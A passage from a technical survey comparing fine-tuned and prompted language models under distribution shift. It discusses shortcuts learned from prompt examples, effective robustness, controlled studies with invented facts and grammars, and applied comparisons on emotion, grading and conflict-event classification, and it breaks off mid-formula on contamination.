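Confavreux and colleagues suggest that the collapse into two clusters could explain why fine-tuning on few examples sometimes generalises worse, but here the fine-tuned and prompted models were about equally accurate on new pairs. The prompted model tended to place the dividing line too close to 45 degrees, as if the task were to judge which of the two numbers is larger. Fine-tuning reduced this bias, which probably came from pretraining, since that comparison is common in ordinary text.

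A prompted model can also learn a shortcut from its examples. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning entry, "hindsight neglect", the model has to judge whether somebody was right to take a bet. The prompt contains ten worked examples with correct answers, but in all of them the good bets win and the bad bets lose. The final question breaks this pattern. In one such question, David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of winning 5, and he wins. The bet has an expected loss of 0.94 × 50 − 0.06 × 5 = 46.70 dollars, so taking it was a mistake. A model that judges bets by their outcome gets all ten examples right but this question wrong.

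The smallest models scored at chance, and many larger ones scored below it. GPT-4 did well on the task in 2023, so these failures are a poor guide to current models. The underlying difficulty remains, because ten examples can fit more than one rule.

Some theoretical work describes in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the model weighs possible rules:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) · P(examples | rule)

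P(rule) is the prior, or how plausible the rule is before the model sees any examples, and it comes from pretraining. In the hindsight neglect task, both rules fit the ten examples perfectly, so the examples don't change the odds between them, and which rule the model favours depends on the prior.

The same formula shows how a prompted model might avoid the shortcut in the shop's reviews, where the line "Sent from our app" predicted the label better than the wording did. Suppose pretraining sets the odds at 1,000 to 1 that labels depend on the wording rather than the app line. The classifier that used only the app line had an average loss 0.22 lower than the one that used only the wording, so a typical review shifts the odds towards the app line by a factor of e^0.22, or about 1.25. After ten such reviews, the odds still favour the wording by about 100 to 1. They are even after about 31 reviews,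 and after 100 they strongly favour the app line.

In this idealised model, the protection comes from a good prior and a small number of examples. The calculation does not depend on whether the weights change. A language model could learn the shortcut from a long prompt with hundreds of the shop's reviews, just as it does from a training set.

The HANS results for Megatron-Turing NLG also show that a prompted model's accuracy depends on which examples it gets. When the developers chose worked examples only from grammatical patterns other than the one in the question, accuracy for most versions of the model peaked at two examples and fell as they added more. When the examples could include the same pattern as the question, accuracy rose with the number of examples. The developers concluded that in-context learning, like fine-tuning, works best when the examples and the test come from the same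 distribution.

The mix of labels in the prompt also affected accuracy. With two examples, the model was right on 70.2% of the HANS pairs, rising to 73% when both examples had the label "entailment". Using more examples and adjusting the decision threshold raised accuracy to 78.6%. Without such corrections, the model relied on word overlap, although nobody had fine-tuned it on MNLI.

Even the order of labels can act as a shortcut. When Confavreux and colleagues strictly alternated "Baz" and "Rud" examples, the model ignored the numbers and gave every new pair the label that came next in the sequence. It did this even for pairs that appeared in the prompt with the other label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. A developer can avoid this problem by shuffling the examples, and the model does not retain any shortcut learned from a prompt once the prompt is removed.

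### What pretraining covers

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned their sentiment classifier only on Amazon reviews, while a large language model's pretraining text contains many kinds of writing in which people express approval or disappointment. This is a good reason to expect a prompted model to do better on tweets, but it also means that tweets may not be out-of-distribution for that model.

Developers also fine-tune most current models to follow instructions after pretraining. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) note in *Flaw or Artifact?* that standard instruction-tuning datasets include classification tasks worded in many ways. A model tested "zero-shot" on sentiment may therefore have trained on thousands of labelled sentiment examples.

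The advantage of prompting could therefore come from coverage, meaning that the training data already included similar texts and tasks. Coverage helps an operator whose texts resemble the training data, but it gives no reason to expect good results on other texts. Extrapolation would mean succeeding on tasks unlike any in training. Distinguishing coverage from extrapolation requires knowing what the model was trained on, which is rarely possible with commercial models.

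Researchers train small transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch on numerical tasks. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), each task was a different linear function. The prompt contained pairs of inputs and outputs, and the trained model predicted the output for a new input about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, used this set-up to test extrapolation. Each task has a hidden vector w with ten entries and a length of 1, and the outputs are

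y = w · x + noise

The possible values of w form a sphere in ten dimensions. Goddard and colleagues trained each model only on tasks whose w lay within an angle φ of a fixed direction, then tested it on tasks from the whole sphere. Each prompt contained enough examples of the test task to determine w.

When φ was below about 120 degrees, the models did well on new tasks inside the training region but worse on tasks outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere. With noisy outputs, this change came at about 135 degrees.

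This is extrapolation, but the models needed very broad coverage to do it fully. In ten dimensions, the region within 120 degrees of a fixed direction contains about 94% of the sphere, and the region within 135 degrees about 99%. Some of the remaining tasks were still quite different from the training tasks, lying up to 60 degrees from the nearest one. Partial extrapolation began at 45 degrees, where the region contains less than 1% of the sphere.

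An ideal Bayesian learner could not have extrapolated this way. If its prior gives a task zero probability, no examples can raise that probability, so it can at best choose the closest task inside the training region. The models that generalised everywhere did so because they did not fully fit the restrictions in their training data. The more specialised models, however, beat least squares on tasks inside their region when the prompt contained only a few examples. Narrow pretraining thus involves the same trade-off as narrow fine-tuning.

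Other work with small models gives more importance to what the training data covered. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-2 model on mathematical functions absent from its training. The model behaved as if it had chosen a function of a kind seen in training and adjusted it to fit the examples. *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023) found that transformers could still learn from examples under mild shifts but lost much of that ability under severe ones.

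According to *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), pretraining on a heavier-tailed distribution of tasks, which gives unusual tasks more weight, helps a model choose the right task under distribution shift. However, it worsens generalisation when training data are limited.

### How the prompt identifies a task

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompt or recognised tasks it had seen in pretraining, and the question is still partly open. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) calls for testing models on genuinely new tasks, to separate learning from recovering tasks seen in training. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but is not the same as running an independent symbolic algorithm. De Wynter (2025),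 in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that it meets the mathematical definition of learning, although the model relies on its prior knowledge and the examples and does not explicitly encode what it observes.

In many tests, two clear descriptions of the same familiar task differ noticeably in how well they work, which suggests that a prompt does more than identify the task. In *Beyond the Next Token*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried more than 30 plausible prompts on each of seven classification datasets. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights averaged 68% accuracy on IMDb reviews and 63% on movie-review sentences, with a standard deviation across prompts of 10 percentage points on both.

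One cause is that these classifiers take the label from the model's prediction of the next word. Qian and colleagues give the example that English grammar makes "tree" much more likely after "It is a" and "insect" more likely after "It is an", whatever the text is about. They therefore added placeholder tokens after the prompt and also used the model's predictions at later positions. On IMDb, this raised the 13-billion-weight model's average accuracy to 82% and cut the standard deviation to 0.2 points. A 70-billion-weight model also became more accurate, but its standard deviation only fell from 7.3 to 7.2 points.

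*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a more extreme result, in which Llama-2-70B-chat's scores with the best and worst prompts differed by 45 points. The order of worked examples can also change accuracy substantially, and *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites evidence that the best order for one model often does not suit another.

Hua and colleagues argue that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompts for each. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts when they scored it by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they instead let the model write an answer and had another model judge whether it matched the correct one, accuracy averaged 90% and the standard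 deviation fell to 0.5 points. Human annotators largely agreed with the judging model.

Individual answers can change even when the average is stable. The annotators checked 50 questions from each benchmark, and for 27% of them the model was right with some prompts and wrong with others. On a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 48%.

The scoring problem also affects real systems. If software accepts only the word "positive" and the model writes "The review is favourable", the software may record an error or the wrong label. Operators can reduce these failures by accepting a wider range of answers, but they need to test this with their own prompt.

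Newer models are still sensitive to how they are prompted. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes later models as depending less on carefully chosen examples but still reacting to phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a finding that instruction-tuned models do consistently worse when valid instructions are phrased in ways they did not see in training.

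### Invented facts in a prompt or in the weights

A controlled comparison of fine-tuning and prompting has to give the model the same information both ways and rule out anything it already knew. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with invented facts in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt. For the largest datasets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model did worse with very long prompts. They then tested both versions on questions that required more than repeating a sentence, and scored each possible answer by the probability the model gave it.

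They started from the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that models fine-tuned on a statement such as "B's mother is A" often cannot answer "Who is A's son?" They used the dataset from that work, which describes fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For others, the training data included both orders. Each test question gave a description from the first group and four names, one of them correct.

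The model was almost always right when the data was in its prompt, but almost always wrong after being fine-tuned on that data, even though random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model tended to choose names that had come after a description in training, all from the second group. In effect, it had learned which names tend to end a sentence, much as a classifier learns a shortcut. Before fine-tuning, and without the data in its prompt, the model scored close to chance, so the answers were not in its pretraining data.

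Lampinen and colleagues also tested other kinds of inference:

- Simple reversals: the data contained 100 comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and the opposite. Prompting did better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin than with the celebrities.
- Syllogisms: given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to infer that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because some syllogisms can be solved by word association, but prompting did much better.
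- A body of connected knowledge: 2,200 short articles described 110 categories of animals and objects, based on real ones but with nonsense words for the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Prompting did better on reversals and syllogisms, and somewhat better even on reworded versions of stated facts.

On the connected articles, fine-tuning alone did better than chance at reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts gave the model another way to reach the answer. For example, a text that says "birds include eagles" may also say that eagles have wings, which makes "eagles are a type of bird" more likely by association.

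The hardest test used categories about which the data gave only one fact, the larger category each belonged to. The model had to infer everything else from that fact. Prompting brought almost no improvement, even though the data contained the necessary information.

The researchers also invented a mathematical procedure, similar to taking a derivative, and used it to test prompting and fine-tuning on new combinations of familiar parts. Prompting did better than fine-tuning with few examples, but its accuracy stayed roughly level as the number of examples grew, while fine-tuning kept improving.

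They then used prompting to improve fine-tuning, by asking a language model to restate and reverse individual sentences and to draw conclusions by connecting one document with all the others. Adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data brought accuracy on the celebrity reversals close to that of prompting. On the connected articles, the improved fine-tuning often did better than prompting. The original documents already implied every valid inference, so fine-tuning improved because the added data stated the conclusions explicitly.

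The result has some limits. All the experiments used one family of models. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made prompting much less accurate, so the advantage depended partly on familiar-looking material. With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

### Learning an invented language

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuning with prompting on meaningless strings of symbols and found that prompting no longer had an advantage. They generated the strings from artificial grammars. One rule, for instance, turns a symbol into either "3 1" or "1 2 3" with equal probability, and other rules combine such pieces into longer strings. The researchers gave the strings to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, either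 as fine-tuning data or in a prompt, without any instruction.

The raw probability of a string is hard to compare between the two methods, because fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting changes the input. Ghosh and colleagues instead used AUROC to measure whether a model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with a single error.

Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language. Every fine-tuned model reached an AUROC above 0.99 with enough examples, such as 512. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, in-context learning averaged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 models to 0.78 for the Qwen models. In-context learning also depended more on which tokens made up the strings, and did worst with tokens that rarely appeared in pretraining.

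For the out-of-distribution test, Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five grammar rules. Fine-tuning and prompting did about equally well, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. The researchers still recommend prompting for new distributions, because fixed weights preserve a model's general abilities. That is a reasonable argument about forgetting, but their out-of-distribution results show no advantage for prompting.

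They also repeated the comparison on MNLI, where fine-tuning generalised better out of distribution. They doubt that result because of contamination and because ordinary language datasets have no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Unequal conditions explain some other disagreements in the literature. For instance, some studies that favoured prompting fine-tuned models for only one to five passes through the data, while Ghosh and colleagues allowed up to 50 and used the best.

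### Why the controlled studies disagree

The three controlled studies asked models to generalise in different ways.

| Study | What was new in the test | What the model could draw on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | Questions that need a reversal or deduction | The stated facts, and practice in such inferences from pretraining | Prompting usually better |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Changed grammar rules | Strings from the original grammar only | About equal, and good only for the closest language |
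| Goddard and colleagues | Functions outside the training region | Examples of the new function in the prompt | Good everywhere if the training region was large enough (no fine-tuning comparison) |

Although the invented facts were new to Gemini, it had already learned the reasoning they required from pretraining text, which contains many passages that state a relation in one direction and later use it in the other. Gemini could apply this skill directly to the facts in its prompt, while the fine-tuned model had to recall them from its weights. Ghosh and colleagues compare prompting to an open-book exam and fine-tuning to a closed-book one, and the comparison fits the celebrity test especially well.

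In the grammar experiment, pretraining helped little with the symbols, and neither method had any information about the changed rules. A model could succeed only as far as the old and new languages overlapped, so it is unsurprising that the two methods did about equally well. The change in rules resembles concept shift. Goddard and colleagues' prompts did contain examples of the new function, but their models could use them only after sufficiently varied training.

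Together, these results suggest that any advantage comes mainly from coverage rather than from fixed weights. If so, a prompted text classifier should lose less accuracy than one fine-tuned on product reviews when judging whether a tweet is favourable, because people use that skill throughout ordinary writing. Its advantage should be smaller when the labels follow a company's private rules, such as which of two similar departments handles a refund, unless the prompt states those rules.

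## Measured comparisons of fine-tuned and prompted models

*Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) includes an early test of whether prompted models lose less accuracy under shift than fine-tuned ones. It compares BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on full training sets, with GPT-3, prompted with only 8 or 16 examples from the same sets. The model the paper calls GPT-3 was mostly code-davinci-002, also known as GPT-3.5.

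### GPT-3 against BERT and RoBERTa

Si and colleagues used five tests. MRQA is a reading-comprehension benchmark with six datasets for training and six from other domains for testing. AdvGLUE contains deliberately altered sentences. Contrast sets contain small expert edits that change the correct answer, so a model that ignores the edit fails. HANS tests for the word-overlap shortcut in inference, and PAWS tests for it in a model trained on QQP to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. For example, "Is the train from Rome to Milan late?" and "Is the train from Milan to Rome late?" share every word but ask different things.

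The scores are F1 for MRQA and accuracy for the rest.

| Test | RoBERTa, ID | RoBERTa, OOD | GPT-3, ID | GPT-3, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRQA, new domains | 81.6 | 62.1 | 79.8 | 77.2 |
| AdvGLUE | 91.7 | 51.7 | 84.2 | 69.3 |
| Contrast set (yes/no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| MNLI to HANS | 89.1 | 77.1 | 77.6 | 75.3 |
| QQP to PAWS | 89.0 | 39.5 | 83.5 | 73.7 |

GPT-3 had a smaller generalisation gap than RoBERTa in all five comparisons. On HANS, the gap was 2.3 points for GPT-3 and 12.0 for RoBERTa. But RoBERTa was more accurate on both MNLI and HANS, so it would also be more accurate on any mixture of the two.

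GPT-3 scored higher than RoBERTa on PAWS. RoBERTa's 39.5% is worse than random guessing, as expected of a model that treats shared words as a sign of shared meaning. But PAWS has more pairs with different meanings than with the same meaning, so a general tendency to answer "different" would also have helped GPT-3.

For the other tests, the better model depends on how much of the traffic is unfamiliar. GPT-3 is more accurate overall once the unfamiliar share exceeds

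(ID deficit) / (ID deficit + OOD lead)

On MRQA, the prompted model scores 1.8 points lower than the fine-tuned model on questions from the fine-tuned model's training domains and 15.1 points higher on questions from new domains, so it has the higher overall score when more than about 11% of questions are from new domains. On AdvGLUE, it has the higher overall score when more than 30% of inputs are adversarial, and few services receive that many adversarial inputs.

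On MRQA, GPT-3 scored 77.2 on the new domains whether its eight prompt examples came from the old domains or the new ones. Si and colleagues suggest that the examples mainly specified the task rather than showing what the texts would look like.

They also measured calibration on factual questions. The fine-tuned system, DPR-BERT, retrieved passages and extracted an answer, while GPT-3 answered without retrieval. DPR-BERT's training examples and GPT-3's prompt examples both came from Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, DPR-BERT's calibration error was 33.1 points and GPT-3's was 1.6. On HotpotQA, where each question requires combining facts, the errors were 45.7 and 24.1. GPT-3's error on HotpotQA was about the same (25.0) when its prompt examples came from that dataset, so the dataset mismatch did not cause the high error. Adding prompt examples raised GPT-3's accuracy on Natural Questions from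 37.0% with two to 42.8% with 64, but did not improve its calibration.

Si and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why GPT-3's gaps were small. GPT-3 was prompted rather than fine-tuned, and it also differed from the fine-tuned models in its pretraining data, training objective, architecture and size. RoBERTa had at most 354 million weights.

### Effective robustness

The HANS result illustrates why the generalisation gap is a poor way to rank models with different ID accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) proposed an alternative, effective robustness. It measures how far a model's OOD accuracy lies above what its ID accuracy predicts:

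ρ(f) = acc_ood(f) − β(acc_id(f))

The function β is a trend fitted to ordinary models. In image classification, the points lie close to a straight line after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. As *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) explains, researchers fit the line on that scale and then convert back:

logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)]

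Suppose w is 1 and b is −1. An ID accuracy of 90% has a logit of 2.20, so the trend predicts an OOD logit of 1.20, or an accuracy of 76.8%. For an ID accuracy of 80%, the trend predicts 59.5%. A prompted model that scores 80% ID and 70% OOD therefore has an effective robustness of 10.5 points. A fine-tuned model that scores 90% ID and 76.8% OOD has an effective robustness of zero, even though its OOD accuracy is higher.

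The second of these two models is the better choice for an operator. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* warns that effective robustness alone does not make a method useful, and also measures how the method changes out-of-distribution accuracy.

Effective robustness can also fall without a loss of OOD accuracy. If fine-tuning raises the prompted model's ID accuracy from 80% to 90% and leaves its OOD accuracy at 70%, its effective robustness drops from 10.5 to −6.8.

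*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) calls the usual measure of effective robustness "single-ID" because it relies on one in-distribution (ID) test set. A zero-shot model has no ID set of its own, so that test set is just another dataset for it. Some of the model's height above the trend therefore reflects how much fine-tuning helps other models on the ID set, rather than how much it harms them elsewhere.

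### 350 models for question answering

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) applied this measure to more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion weights. The ID set was SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia articles. The 15 OOD sets included questions about Reddit posts, Amazon reviews, medical articles, film plots and school textbooks.

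Fully fine-tuned models followed a single trend between SQuAD score and out-of-distribution (OOD) score. Architecture did not affect their robustness, and size had little effect. Models trained with two methods meant to improve robustness followed the same trend, so only a better SQuAD score reliably accompanied a better OOD score.

Zero-shot models and models with examples in the prompt lay well above the line, but their advantage in actual OOD scores was much smaller. The best fine-tuned model on SQuAD and the best model using in-context learning had similar average scores on the 15 other datasets, although the fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. For someone whose questions are mostly about Wikipedia, with a few about other texts, the fine-tuned model was the safer choice.

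Among models fine-tuned on a few examples, those with a newly added output layer stayed near the main trend, while those that kept their pretrained output layer and learned to generate the answer were more robust. Awadalla and colleagues trained two of the more robust models that stood out, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B, on different numbers of examples. As the number rose from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD scores improved and effective robustness declined. These examples updated the weights, so the result isn't evidence about long prompts. It fits the idea that training gradually specialises a model, but as in the 80% and 90% example above, part of the decline could come from better SQuAD scores alone.

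The averages also hide differences between test sets. On a second set of Wikipedia questions, all models did nearly as well as on SQuAD, so prompted models had little room to show an advantage. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with web search results, most prompted models had no extra robustness; the exceptions were GPT-J and the 175-billion-weight OPT. The study used SQuAD as its only ID set and trained most fine-tuned models only once.

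### Equal models and equal numbers of examples

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, objected that neither earlier study compared prompting and fine-tuning under equal conditions. GPT-3 had about 500 times as many weights as the RoBERTa model it outperformed, and it was given 16 examples, while RoBERTa was trained on a full dataset. The comparison supports a conclusion about those models but not about prompting and fine-tuning in general.

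They therefore prompted and fine-tuned the same models, seven versions of OPT with 125 million to 30 billion weights, all pretrained on the same text. Each model got 16 examples, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data for 40 passes, and the researchers repeated this with ten different sets of examples. The fine-tuned models kept their pretrained output layer and answered "Yes" or "No". For OOD tests, the researchers used the word-overlap part of HANS for models given inference examples from MNLI or the smaller RTE dataset, and PAWS for models given examples from QQP.

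On HANS, fine-tuning matched or beat prompting at most model sizes. It led by 8 to 12 points in models with 6.7 or 13 billion parameters. At 30 billion, it matched prompting after training on MNLI and trailed by two points after training on RTE. In Pythia, another family of models, fine-tuning matched or beat prompting at every size from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and led by six points at the largest.

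Much of fine-tuning's lead at the middle sizes came from weak prompting. With MNLI or QQP examples in the prompt, most OPT models did about as well on out-of-distribution data as always giving the more common answer. Only the largest model generalised well from MNLI prompts, and only in four of ten runs. It averaged just 71.4% even on a simplified two-class version of MNLI itself. A tie with a model that has barely learned the task is weak evidence about today's prompted models, which are far better at it. Fine-tuning often failed too, and only 10 of the 70 models trained on QQP did better on QQP itself than always giving the more common answer.

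The results also depended on the choice of checkpoint, a version of the weights saved during training. When Mosbach and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best ID score, only the largest models generalised well to HANS, but smaller models did too when they picked by HANS score. They conclude that fine-tuning outperforms prompting at 30 billion weights, but the differences of zero and minus two points above come from checkpoints picked by ID score. Picking by OOD score uses the test answers and favours fine-tuning, because only training produces many checkpoints to pick from.

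An operator can use a small labelled sample from the new source to choose between checkpoints. Mosbach and colleagues scored each training checkpoint of a 13-billion-parameter model on 50 out-of-distribution (OOD) examples and on the full OOD set. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99, and 50 examples were enough to tell checkpoints that generalised from those that did not, because accuracy changed greatly during training. Near 50% accuracy, a score on 50 examples has a standard error of about seven points, so it cannot distinguish two checkpoints that differ by two or three points.

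More training data raised the larger models' OOD accuracy. This is compatible with the decline that Awadalla and colleagues found, because they measured effective robustness, which falls when OOD accuracy rises by less than the trend predicts from the gain in ID accuracy.

Other comparisons of fine-tuning and prompting on the same model have also given mixed results. In Lampinen and colleagues' tests with invented facts, prompting mostly did better than fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues found that the two performed almost equally on changed grammars. They also noted that newer or larger models weren't always better at in-context learning. For instance, Llama-2-7B did better than Llama-3.1-8B.

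Comparing a small fine-tuned encoder with a very large prompted model is unequal, but it can still be useful to an operator who is choosing between them and needs to know which works better. To test whether training on a narrow dataset does harm, researchers can compare fine-tuned and prompted versions of the same model.

### Emotion classification in November 2026

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent comparison of this unequal, practical kind. The researchers sorted social-media texts into joy, sadness, anger and fear, using ten datasets in five languages. The three best zero-shot systems were Jev, GPT-6 Luna (a general OpenAI model) and OpenAI Decisions, a service that runs on GPT-6 Luna and returns a probability for each option. The researchers compared these with two small encoders, tabularisai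 and XLM-EMO, which already had some training on emotions. They fine-tuned each encoder separately on each dataset and tested every resulting model on all the other datasets.

The table shows average macro F1, out of 100. The second column leaves out two datasets that XLM-EMO's developers had used to train it.

| System | Ten datasets | Eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, zero-shot | 70.8 | 67.9 |
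| OpenAI Decisions, zero-shot | 70.7 | 68.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna, zero-shot | 70.6 | 68.0 |
| tabularisai, fine-tuned on the target dataset | 71.7 | 69.4 |
| tabularisai, fine-tuned on another dataset | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| XLM-EMO, fine-tuned on the target dataset | – | 69.0 |
| XLM-EMO, fine-tuned on another dataset | – | 59.6 |
| XLM-EMO, as published | – | 61.6 |

The zero-shot systems scored about one point below encoders trained on the target dataset and 8 to 15 points above encoders trained on a different dataset. XLM-EMO did slightly worse after fine-tuning on a different dataset than with no further training. For tabularisai, whose original training data were synthetic, fine-tuning on a different dataset improved its score by about three points.

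The one-point deficit is uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for Jev against tabularisai runs from 4.0 points behind to 0.7 ahead. Piccolo and colleagues had decided to call two systems equivalent if the data ruled out a difference of more than two points, and these data do not. They calculate that even if the true difference were zero, they would have needed test sets four to seven times as large to show equivalence.

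The average also combines very different results. The zero-shot systems beat the encoders by 13 to 16 points on BRIGHTER, a German dataset with 1,388 training texts, but lost by 17 to 22 points on GoEmotions, an English dataset with 24,802. For a new dataset, the 95% prediction interval for Jev runs from 22 points behind to 20 ahead, so the average is almost no help in predicting which approach would win on an operator's data.

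Training-set size may explain some of this spread, but two other datasets as small as BRIGHTER showed no clear advantage for zero-shot systems. Labelling conventions are another possible cause. In the version of GoEmotions used here, "joy" covers many kinds of positive feeling. Jev labelled 306 of the 2,034 joyful texts as anger and 169 as sadness, compared with 126 and 40 for the encoder trained on GoEmotions. An encoder can learn an unusual meaning of "joy" from thousands of examples, while a zero-shot system relies on the everyday meaning and the short description in its prompt.

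Jev's lead over encoders trained on other data is better supported, though less so for XLM-EMO. After correction for multiple tests, Jev beat the transferred tabularisai on eight of ten datasets but the transferred XLM-EMO on only one of eight. The statistical model for new datasets also supports only the lead over tabularisai. Someone without labelled data could use XLM-EMO as published, which reduces the zero-shot advantage to about six points.

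Piccolo and colleagues wrote their hypotheses after seeing every system's average score but before running any paired test, and they did not preregister their analysis plan. They also chose the three leading zero-shot systems based on their results, which slightly biases the comparison in favor of zero-shot use. A fourth system, the small open model Qwen3.5-2B, averaged only 57.1.

Prompt wording had little effect on the leading systems' scores. Across four versions of the question, each with a different order of options, their scores had a standard deviation of about one point. Qwen3.5-2B's scores had a standard deviation of 7.3 points, and the model chose the first option in about a third of cases instead of the expected quarter.

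The zero-shot systems that return probabilities were also better calibrated than the encoders. Their calibration errors were about 9 or 10 points, while the encoders' were 13 on their own dataset and 20 to 23 on others. Temperature scaling with labelled texts from the target dataset reduced all of these errors to between 4 and 6 points. Fitting the temperature on the encoder's own dataset, which requires no target labels, left errors of 10 to 12 points on other datasets.

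### Judging answers in several languages

In the emotion study, the prompted and fine-tuned models differed in size and pretraining. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, removed these differences by testing the same models before and after fine-tuning. The models graded answers in English, Spanish or Basque on a scale from 1 to 5. For the 100,000 training examples and the ID test set (RECON), GPT models wrote each answer to merit a particular grade. For the OOD test set (FLASK), people graded the answers.

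The table shows the correlation with the correct grades in English for two sizes of Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque.

| Model | ID, zero-shot | ID, fine-tuned | OOD, zero-shot | OOD, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Latxa 70B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Fine-tuning improved the smaller model on both the in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) sets. It improved the larger model on the ID set but made it worse on the OOD set. The same pattern held in Spanish and Basque. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that the smaller model lacked the knowledge to grade well and gained from any supervision, while the larger one already had that knowledge and picked up a bias. With each pass through the data, the larger model gave more answers the top grade. It became slightly better at judging conciseness and readability but clearly worse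 at judging logic and factual accuracy.

This is direct evidence that fine-tuning can harm a capable model under shift, with size and pretraining held constant. The shift was unusual, however, because the meaning of a grade probably changed along with the texts. The grade a GPT model aimed for when writing an answer may differ from the grade a person would give it, and a model trained on the intended grades learns that standard. The results also depend on the metric. For the 8B model in English, fine-tuning improved the correlation but raised the squared error from 3.2 to 3.8.

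Zero-shot GPT-5.2 did best on FLASK, with a correlation of 0.68 in English. On in-distribution data, the fine-tuned 8B model matched GPT-5.2 in English and Spanish and beat it in Basque, by 0.81 to 0.70.

### Classifying conflict events

Fine-tuned models outperformed prompted ones more clearly in a study of terrorist attacks. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) used short descriptions from the Global Terrorism Database, which assigns each incident one or more of nine types. The fine-tuned models were trained on 170,623 incidents from before 2017, and the test used 2,000 later ones. The test descriptions were therefore written later than the training descriptions, but the database and its coding rules stayed the same.

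| Model | How Meher used it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT, pretrained on texts about conflict | fine-tuned | 79.7% |
| Confli-mBERT, based on a general encoder | fine-tuned | 75.8% |
| ConflLlama, 8 billion weights | fine-tuned | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | zero-shot | 65.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | zero-shot | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | zero-shot | 56.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion weights | zero-shot | 51.9% |

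Two smaller zero-shot models scored 31%. Gemini matched the fine-tuned models on bombings, with an F1 of 95, because words such as "detonated" identify these attacks. The three commercial models scored between 3 and 9 on the type "Unknown", while ConfliBERT scored 65. The database's coders have their own practice for labeling an attack "Unknown", but the prompt only listed the category.

That one label accounts for much of the difference. About 11% of incidents in the full test period have it, and ConfliBERT identified 55% of them. If the 2,000 incidents are similar and Gemini had done equally well on that label, its accuracy would have risen by roughly six points to about 72%, close to the weakest fine-tuned model but still behind the others.

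Meher used a single prompt that included no worked examples and left the model no room to reason, and acknowledges that better prompts would probably help. The obvious first changes to try are adding a few examples of "Unknown" incidents or a sentence stating the coders' rule. The study also used cheaper commercial models rather than the strongest available. It is good evidence that fine-tuning on abundant labels beats a quick prompt, but weaker evidence about what a careful prompt could achieve.

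### Contamination

Contamination, meaning test data or near copies of it in a model's pretraining data, is hard to rule out for any of the commercial models because most of the test sets have been on the internet for years.

The possible effect of contamination is easy to calculate. If a model remembers the answers to a share m of the test set and has an accuracy of a on the rest, its measured accuracy is

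m + (1 − m)a

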